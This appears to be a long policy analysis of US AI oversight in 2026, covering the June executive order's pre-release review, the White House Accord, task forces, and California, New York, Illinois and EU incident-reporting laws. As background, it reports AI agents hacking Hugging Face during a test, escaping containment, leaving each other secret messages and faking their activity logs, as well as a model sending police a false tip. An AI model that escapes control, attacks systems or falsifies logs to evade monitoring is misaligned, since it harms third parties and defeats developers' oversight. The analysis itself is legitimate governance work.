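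Politicians' behaviour is weaker evidence of what voters want, but it suggests the same thing. In Florida, an industry-funded group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor. He won and publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

### Campaign money on both sides

That group was Leading the Future, one of two large networks of political committees that fought over AI in 2026. They disagreed mainly about how strictly to regulate and whether federal law should override state laws, not about how to respond to security incidents. The figures below come from NDTV Profit:

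| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known backers | Greg Brockman of OpenAI, the investor Marc Andreessen | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, other AI safety advocates |
| Position | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |
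| New York race of Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Bores, a Democrat who wrote New York's AI law, lost his primary in June. The networks do not divide along party lines. Leading the Future has a Republican arm and a Democratic one, and Public First also supported several Republicans. Most of those Republicans seem to have lost, judging by UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The individual donors were less balanced. Miller and colleagues put the contributions of Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz at $116 million, mainly to Republicans.

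Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its better record doesn't prove that its money worked better. Sledge (2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*) found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending up to late October had gone to contested general-election races. The groups had spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Observers he interviewed thought the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested.

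Amodei gave Public First $1 million, according to Sledge. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not go to elections, but the money still supports a campaign for rules that the administration opposes. An official who already distrusted Anthropic would probably see it as a political opponent, and an official with good reasons to restrict the company would now find it harder to convince anyone that those reasons weren't political.

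### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* reports that they will hold the Senate 56 to 44 and had gained 42 House seats by mid-November. The war with Iran and the cost of living influenced the election more than AI did, but the result changes who can question developers and the administration.

Republicans will control the committees until January 2027, when Democrats will take over and decide on hearings and subpoenas. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts said technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing", according to Miller and colleagues. House Democrats in line to lead committees have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress, but for now the companies can decline.

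The administration has at least as much to worry about as the companies. The five senators could only ask for the standards behind the June order, but a committee chair can demand the documents, including any CAISI evaluation the Commerce Department relied on. The department could no longer leave a letter unanswered without consequence, though it might resist, and a court fight could last much of the two years before the next election.

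Hawley will lose the chair of his subcommittee, and with it control of the OpenAI investigation. Democrats asked OpenAI many of the same questions, so they have little reason to drop the investigation. Gabe Evans, one of the Republicans alarmed by the closed-door demonstration in April, lost his Colorado seat to Manny Rutinel, an author of the state's AI law. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI law, also won a House seat.

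New laws are harder to pass, because blocking a bill takes far fewer allies in Congress than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so all 56 Democrats would still need four Republicans. Leading the Future's spokesman also pointed to the 60-vote requirement. If President Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. He reminded reporters the day after the election that "I have the power of the veto", according to The Tribune's *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*.

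Hawley and the other Republicans who want limits on developers therefore have more influence after their party's defeat than such a small group usually would. Democrats can investigate on their own but need these Republicans' votes to pass a bill. A bill on incident reporting or developers' liability might attract four Republican senators. If it also restricted how the Commerce Department uses export controls, supporting it would mean voting against their own president, and few have shown any wish to do that over AI.

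## What can the US federal government require of a developer?

A company does not need a federal licence to release a new frontier model in the United States. Officials can ask to see the model early, ask to test it, and ask the company to audit its own controls, but the company can legally refuse each request. The Commerce Department can use export controls to override a refusal, if its disputed reading of the law is right. Its June order against Anthropic also made the other requests harder to refuse, because developers have now seen what can happen to a company that doesn't agree.

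| What the developer faces | Who decides | Voluntary? | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release, under Executive Order 14409 | The director of the NSA decides which models qualify | Yes | No penalty in the order |
| The vulnerability clearinghouse, under the same order | The Treasury leads it | Yes | No penalty in the order |
| Testing by CAISI | CAISI and the developer, by agreement | Yes | No penalty |
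| The White House Accord on controls and audits | The six companies that signed it | Yes | No legal penalty |
| An export-control letter | The Commerce Department | No | Criminal and civil penalties |
| A Federal Trade Commission demand for information | The commission | No | A court can enforce the demand |

### Which models the executive order covers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before Commerce acted against Anthropic. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for review of any "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking ability crosses a threshold that the NSA director sets using classified tests. The director must first consult several officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security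 Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

Because the tests are classified, a developer can't work out from public documents whether its model qualifies. David Sacks wrote on X that the review was for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for small updates to existing ones, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). People familiar with the plans told Politico that officials would look only at US developers' top products and exempt cheaper ones, as Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* notes.

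The order's threshold is based only on hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at finding software flaws would fall outside the order.

### How review before release works

The order sets out a sequence that a developer can join or ignore:

1. While a model is still in development, the company asks the government whether it is a covered frontier model.
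2. If it is, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The company and officials together choose the trusted partners that get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.
4. The company releases the model. Officials have no power under the order to approve or reject it.

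The 30 days are counted back from the model's release to partners, not from its public release. If a company planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September, two months before the public.

An earlier draft had a 90-day review window, but Trump rejected it in May, Tom's Hardware (2026) reports. Sacks called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because a company could do the review alongside its other preparations and release on schedule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could be too short to identify the risks. UK AISI needed only hours to find a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, so a month is enough to find some weaknesses. But OpenAI's agents crossed the company's internet boundary in May and were still not contained in July, even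 though OpenAI had unlimited access to them.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing or permit system. This gives developers limited protection, because it restricts only what officials can do under that section, and Commerce used a different law against Anthropic. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that felt officials had made the review compulsory could not sue under it.

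The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked in June whether the government might use the review to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. Within weeks, on the day Commerce lifted its controls, Anthropic promised designated government partners early access to its future models. That promise closely resembles step 2, and Anthropic negotiated it while its best products were offline or restricted.

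The government also wants to use the models it reviews. On 5 June, Trump signed a memorandum directing national-security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA therefore reviews models that it must also help put into use. It might review a useful model less strictly, or ask a developer for things that have little to do with safety.

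### The secret framework

Officials had until 1 August to turn these few paragraphs into a working framework, and an official confirmed on 3 August that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that participating companies don't have to disclose that they took part. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing their models with other governments, a restriction that would matter a great deal to UK AISI.

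The White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), open-source developers, who let anyone download their models, were largely absent from the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework. A company that knows what reviewers look for can plan a release around it, which gives it a commercial advantage over smaller rivals that have to guess.

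Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* objects that outsiders can't judge whether the evaluators are competent or whether a company passed because of its political connections. The same doubt applies when officials block a model, as they did with Fable 5. The article accepts that publishing some details could help an attacker, but says there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model.

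Semafor's columnist is less worried, and thinks there isn't much to hide yet because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. On this view, the review mainly gives the government early knowledge of new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That may well be what the NSA gets. It is also a reason not to treat the review as a safety check, though a bank or hospital might do so if a developer mentioned that its model had been reviewed.

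### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Section 2(d) addresses the large number of software flaws that AI systems now find. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join. The clearinghouse is responsible for coordinating who scans which software, confirming that reported flaws are real, and deciding which to fix first and how to distribute the patches.

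Without coordination, three companies might scan the same free software and send its volunteer maintainers three overlapping sets of reports. The timing of patches also matters, because attackers can use a patch to locate the flaw it fixes. If one supplier fixes a shared component on Monday and another waits until Friday, attackers have four days to use the flaw against the second supplier's customers.

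The clearinghouse was due by 2 July. A week later, the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the next year's budget. The Service also warned that a central collection of sensitive details about models and threats could become a target.

Patching still seemed to be going badly by the end of the year. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, describes a string of outages at banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies caused by patches for flaws that AI had found. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate such patches, so either it wasn't doing the job well or there were more patches than it could handle. The outages might also have been worse without it.

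After the midterm elections, the White House removed Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director who had implemented the executive order. A person familiar with the change said Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. His successor, Kirsten Davies, was the Pentagon's chief information officer and had run cybersecurity at large companies, including Unilever.

### CAISI's tests

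CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic well before the executive order that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for publishing the results. The order somewhat reduced CAISI's standing, since it put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models qualify and gave the Commerce Department, through NIST, only a consulting role.

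The center is also very small. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Leading the Future, the industry-backed campaign network, spent more than five times the center's annual budget on the 2026 elections. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The administration has also renamed the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because Trump wants agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

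CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more of both.

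The center still publishes advice. In October it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, such as giving agents as little access as possible and starting a run only once leaders are satisfied with the risk assessment. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) calls the guidance the first government effort of its kind. But customers can't learn anything about a particular model from general advice to companies. The Associated Press compares this with car safety, where government researchers run crash tests themselves, publish the data and set national standards.

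CAISI's weakness is also a problem for the government. The Commerce Department relies on CAISI for evaluations, as Jeffrey Kessler told Congress. If the department wants to restrict another model, its case will depend partly on the work of a center that has no permanent head and has published no findings recently.

### GPT-5.6 and the choice of customers

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 arrived in late June, more than a month before the framework was ready. OpenAI limited public access to it on 26 June after discussions with the administration, according to the five senators' letter published by Senator Warner's office. Fable 5 was still offline, so OpenAI had a strong reason to agree.

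Sam Altman's objection to "the government picking the customers" is serious. Early access to a powerful model lets a bank find and fix its own flaws before attackers have a similar tool, which gives it an advantage over competing banks that aren't on the list. Tom's Hardware relays a Cato Institute analyst's worry that officials could use their say over trusted partners as a weapon. For example, they could leave out a company that had criticized the president, and nobody outside would know why.

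But if access is limited, somebody has to choose who gets it, and officials may distrust a developer's choices, as they did with Anthropic's Mythos list. A developer may also prefer customers who pay well, while the executive order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get these tools. Officials could answer much of Altman's objection by publishing the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, even if they kept the list private.

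### GPT-6 Astra

The framework already existed when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out Astra reaching Critical for cyber, the top level on its own scale of dangerous capabilities. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was the first model it had placed at that level, and it began releasing the model two days later.

CBS News reports that Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra for government review. A full 30-day review before 3 September would have had to start by 4 August, one day after the official confirmed that the framework was final. Officials may have started almost immediately, had less than 30 days, or begun before the framework was finished. They do not appear to have published test results, announced conditions, or confirmed that Astra is a covered frontier model.

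The public version of OpenAI's model refuses advanced hacking requests, and the company limited the model's full abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI may have chosen these restrictions itself, or officials may have asked for them in private.

The Critical rating has no federal legal effect. OpenAI wrote the scale, applied it and decided what should follow, and it could lawfully have released the model without showing it to the government. On the public evidence, Astra was at least as worrying as Fable 5, yet the government took Fable 5 offline and let Astra go ahead. Officials could point out that nobody had reported a jailbreak of Astra to the Treasury Secretary. They may also have given OpenAI credit for coming to them first.

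### The White House Accord, clause by clause

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates for them, which CNA (2026) reports from a White House statement:

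| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
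| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and make sure the company fixes what they find | "Will aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

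The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the agreement as acknowledging that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Trump called the agreement morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

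Unlike the executive order, the Accord covers biological and chemical dangers and the behaviour of models during training, which is when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped. Keeping all four promises would probably make a company safer. The board committee could matter most, because it lets worried engineers and auditors bypass an executive who wants to meet a release date.

The weaknesses are in the auditing. Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. None of the four clauses entitles the government or the public to read the reports. The clauses also don't settle how much an auditor gets to see, which was Josh Hawley's complaint about the Hugging Face assessment.

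The dates are also slightly odd, because the companies are to hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls. An auditor can start by examining what exists, but a company that sets its standards after choosing its auditor could set ones it already meets. The committee's date is less firm than the others, as the companies only "aim" for it.

A company that misses a date in the Accord breaks no law. But if it publicly announced controls and did not operate them, the Federal Trade Commission could argue that it had deceived its customers. Nobody seems to have tested that argument on an AI safety pledge. Some companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign the Accord and so have no commitments under it.

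### Two task forces

Jay Clayton's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed the dates. According to MeriTalk, it has 120 days from its creation on 4 October to send the president its recommendations. The deadline is therefore 1 February 2027, the day after the Accord's last deadline, so Clayton will have to finish his advice just as the companies' first results come in.

The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Their job is to coordinate federal policy and consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Stephen Miller has since replaced Susie Wiles, who had helped handle the Fable 5 dispute, as chief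 of staff.

A developer can ignore a recommendation from the task force, but the members' own agencies are harder to ignore, because Ferguson's agency can demand documents and Michael's is a large customer. Clayton said in October that the public wants "to know the government is the cop on the beat". He also said the government should stay informed without "holding people back".

The Justice Department has its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which it set up in a memorandum of 13 October and announced on 5 November. National Law Review (2026) sets out its six tasks:

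- organize the department's civil and criminal enforcement involving AI;
- keep different offices' investigations from colliding;
- recommend priorities for enforcement;
- act as the main contact for Clayton's group;
- take over the work of an earlier AI task force and coordinate the civil lawsuits the department brings over AI;
- write guidance on prosecutions and on judging companies' compliance measures, and advise on new laws.

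None of these gives a developer a new duty. The compliance guidance could still influence companies' behavior, because a company under investigation wants to show prosecutors that it took reasonable care. If the task force asks, prosecutors must also notify it before opening an AI investigation or bringing charges. National Law Review predicts that this will slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to argue their case.

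The memorandum is mostly about people who misuse AI, such as foreign spies and fraudsters. In the June executive order, the president also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. It would be harder to prosecute a developer whose agents broke in during a test, because the main federal hacking law generally requires intent. OpenAI could argue that nobody intended its agents to attack Hugging Face.

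### Voluntary terms or a law?

The best argument for voluntary terms is speed. The administration went from an executive order to a finished framework in about two months, and from the Accord to agreed dates in about nine weeks. Officials can also revise a framework in a week when models change, while a statutory definition may be out of date before it takes effect.

Companies sometimes give the government valuable information without a legal duty to do so, as they did with weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that US developers had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. Federal agencies examined the discoveries with the companies and announced on 2 December that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".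 This is roughly how cooperation should work, but the agencies did not name the affected systems, so outsiders have to take the conclusion on trust.

But companies can sign a pledge quickly and still take a long time to act on it. In July 2023, the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* (2024) describes more progress on security and on testing models for weaknesses than on publicly reporting what models could do. It was unclear whether the pledge had led to any of this progress. When FedScoop asked 16 signatories after the 2024 election whether they would keep their promises, only a few said they would. Public reporting is the sort of promise a company has least reason to keep voluntarily, and the Accord doesn't include it.

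Critics call this self-regulation, and Trump more or less agreed when he said firms should police themselves. The description fits the Accord but fits the June order poorly, because Anthropic lost control of its own products. Senator Mark Warner and four colleagues argued more precisely in their August letter that a rigorous and predictable process "requires a statutory framework". They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the classified testing, and under what legal authority. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly calls for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith".

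The senators have the better argument for the long run. Voluntary terms were a reasonable start in June, when officials needed access to models within weeks and had no law to rely on. But a developer that follows the current process has no assurance that Commerce will not act against its model, and the public cannot check the findings. Congress could fix both problems and still let officials act quickly in an emergency.

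Congress has several proposals but no law that does this:

- The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. As its title suggests, its main concern is discrimination, not hacking.
- A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would set rules for transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models.
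- The Sanders and Casar bill would go furthest, by pausing advanced development.
- The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen Commerce's export powers without creating a review process.

A narrower bill could make the Accord's four layers compulsory for every frontier developer, including those that never signed it. The six companies would find the bill awkward to oppose because they have already promised to do these things and signed a statement that codifying them might make sense. But government staff would have to read the auditors' reports and recognize bad ones, and CAISI could not do much of that on $10 million a year.

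## When must a developer tell the government about an incident?

Under the laws in force in late 2026, a developer rarely has to tell the government about an incident. No federal statute specifically requires developers to report AI incidents. California has a reporting law, but a state official said it didn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws with shorter deadlines, and the EU has its own reporting requirement. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies still mostly decide how, when and what to report.

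### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them, and this results in death or injury.
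- A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An agent that broke into a hospital's billing system and caused $10 million in damage would be far below the $1 billion threshold.

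The rule on weights is also narrow. If a foreign spy copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to tell California until someone was hurt as a result, even though weights are the part of a model that export law most clearly protects.

New York's RAISE Act originally went further, covering events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" even if nobody had been harmed yet, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced much of the text with California's. New York kept a much shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

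Illinois enacted SB 315 in the summer of 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists incident categories similar to California's. Developers must publish safety frameworks from 1 January 2028, and the duty to report incidents may start on the same date.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for the most powerful ones, to report serious incidents. A code of practice adds deadlines for the companies that sign it. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, these companies must send an initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

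| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | In force | 1 January 2027 | Possibly 1 January 2028 | In force |
| Who must report | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Frontier developers, defined much as in California | Frontier developers, defined much as in California | Developers of models with systemic risk |
| What counts | The four kinds of incident above | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment |
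| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour rule, police or another suitable authority | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general; for the 24-hour rule, police or another suitable authority | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
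| What becomes public | Reports exempt from records requests; anonymized annual summary for lawmakers | Nothing before 2027 | Summaries and redacted copies of safety audits | No duty to share lessons across the industry |
| Enforcement | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Attorney general; no private lawsuits | Attorney general and emergency agency | Fines by the Commission |

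California's penalty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company just above that threshold, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

### The Hugging Face dates under each law

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The table shows how each law would have applied if it had been in force at the time. It also includes a federal bill from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, which would give developers seven days to report an incident.

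| Law or bill | What starts the clock | Deadline if the incident qualified | Was a report due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Discovery, on 20 July | 4 August | No, according to a state official |
| New York | OpenAI's own determination, probably 20 July or later | 23 July or later | Probably not, on California's reading |
| Illinois | Facts that support a reasonable belief, on 20 July or earlier | 23 July or earlier | Probably not, on California's reading |
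| EU code | OpenAI's awareness, on 20 July | 22 July to 4 August | Unclear, but OpenAI notified EU authorities |
| Moran's bill | Discovery, on 20 July | 27 July | Probably, if Commerce had designated the model |

New York gives the company the most control over when the reporting period starts. Hochul wrote that the 72 hours run from when a developer has "made or reached the determination" that a critical safety incident has occurred, in a memo reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The time a company spends deciding whether an incident has occurred therefore doesn't count toward the 72 hours.

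Illinois counts the deadline from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe there has been an incident. If OpenAI's staff had recognized their agents' methods in Hugging Face's post of 16 July, the deadline would have been 19 July. This rule is better than counting from when executives conclude there was an incident, because investigators can more easily check what a company's staff knew.

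At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Snow was probably right about three of the four categories, since nobody died or got hurt and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. The deception category is harder to dismiss. METR's assessment, published 16 days after he spoke, found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. An agent that fakes its logs is arguably deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not falsified records, so the exception for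 evaluations might not apply.

The remaining question is whether the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and reasonable people could disagree about that. Under SB 53 the developer decides first, so the state may never hear about a case the developer considers minor. California does not appear to have revisited its position since METR's findings.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI, whose leaders opposed it, has since called for a stronger SB 53.

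SB 53 gives the state other ways to learn about such an incident. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months by default. They must also follow their own published safety frameworks, and the attorney general can seek penalties if they don't. So OpenAI could in principle have broken SB 53 through its conduct before the attack, even if it had no duty to report the attack.

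In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by the AI governance think tank GovAI. GovAI objects that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation after a notification.

### Deadlines that start too late

All four deadlines depend on the developer noticing or understanding what happened, and developers have often been slow to notice. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false tip that its model sent Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga, which sells products for detecting attacks, wrote the article, but the dates come from the developers' own disclosures.

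If the false tip had been a critical safety incident, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen 87 days after the tip was sent, and New York's 72-hour deadline about 75 days after. The difference is small compared with the time nobody was aware of the problem. GovAI therefore wants laws to specify which data developers must preserve and to require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer. OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about a breach of government data had a different cause, since OpenAI reportedly knew about the breach for weeks before it notified anyone.

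### A jailbreak that hurts nobody

A narrow jailbreak that causes no harm, such as the one Amazon found in Fable 5, would probably not be reportable under any of these laws. In that case, nobody stole weights, died or suffered a known loss. California's deception category doesn't fit either, because it covers a model that deceives its developer, not a person who gets around the model's safeguards. The EU's definition requires actual harm or disruption.

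The voluntary guidance that CAISI and two security agencies published in October also excludes jailbreaks. It defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's controls. According to National Law Review, the guidance treats an action as instructed if an attacker directed it.

Moran's bill would come closer, because it covers capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A universal jailbreak of a Mythos-class model might reveal such a capability, but a prompt that finds known flaws in sample code probably wouldn't.

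Anthropic is the exception, because it promised in June to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. It made the promise after an order about an incident that no law required it to report. A reporting law could set a severity threshold so that it covers serious jailbreaks but not minor ones.

### What the federal government has proposed

In a statement on 9 October, the Super Intelligence Force called disclosing and fixing incidents a national security obligation, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). But nobody has identified a reporting law that a company would break by ignoring the statement, and the mandatory reports that Clayton later described were still under consideration.

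The voluntary guidance of 16 October is more specific. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that an event can count as a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses, meaning events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. It asks developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that agents can't alter, find the root cause, and strengthen controls before they restart a system. Federal agencies have therefore asked developers to report far more than California requires.

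TechRadar's contributor counts roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The guidance does less for these victims because it is mainly for organizations that train or test agents, which the victims were not doing at the time. SB 53 has a similar gap, as it requires the developer to report to the state but doesn't require it to warn the company its agents broke into.

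Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress, would require developers to report incidents involving certain AI models. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* explains that the Commerce Department would designate these models. Reportable incidents would include theft of weights, attempts to evade human oversight, and resistance to shutdown. Unlike SB 53, the bill would require reports even if nobody had been hurt. Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours.

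A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, has sponsors from both parties, Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. According to RadarFirst, which sells incident-management software, the bill covers transparency, independent evaluation and serious-incident reporting. It would also override state laws on the same subjects.

### Overriding the states

According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, the FRONTIER Act's sponsor says the federal bill would pre-empt, or displace, state laws including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors, and set conditions for their own purchases of AI. California's lawsuit against OpenAI rests partly on such a general law.

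A single federal rule would spare developers from dealing with different recipients and deadlines in three states, as they do now. But *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* warns that the bill's pre-emption of state requirements does not depend on its new federal duties remaining in force. If a court struck down the federal transparency requirements, perhaps because they compel companies to speak, the pre-emption could survive, and developers might then have no transparency duty under either federal or state law. The analysis says one added sentence would fix this.

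Congress could also avoid duplicate reports without overriding state laws. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standards, and violating them would count as violating California's law. New York's law has a similar provision, according to Davis Polk. If federal officials added firm deadlines to their voluntary guidance, California could make that guidance binding on any developer that opted in.

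### What aviation and cybersecurity suggest

Supporters of AI incident reporting often point to aviation. Pilots, mechanics and others can confidentially report a near miss to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs as a neutral third party. Reporting is voluntary, and the system is not meant to punish people. *AI Incident Reporting*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the system with helping to reduce deaths drastically. Its contribution is hard to verify because aircraft, training and air traffic control were improving over the same period.

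Hoefer points out that a candid report describes what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. SB 53 keeps these reports from the public but does not stop the attorney general from using one against the company that filed it. GovAI recommends piloting "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports.

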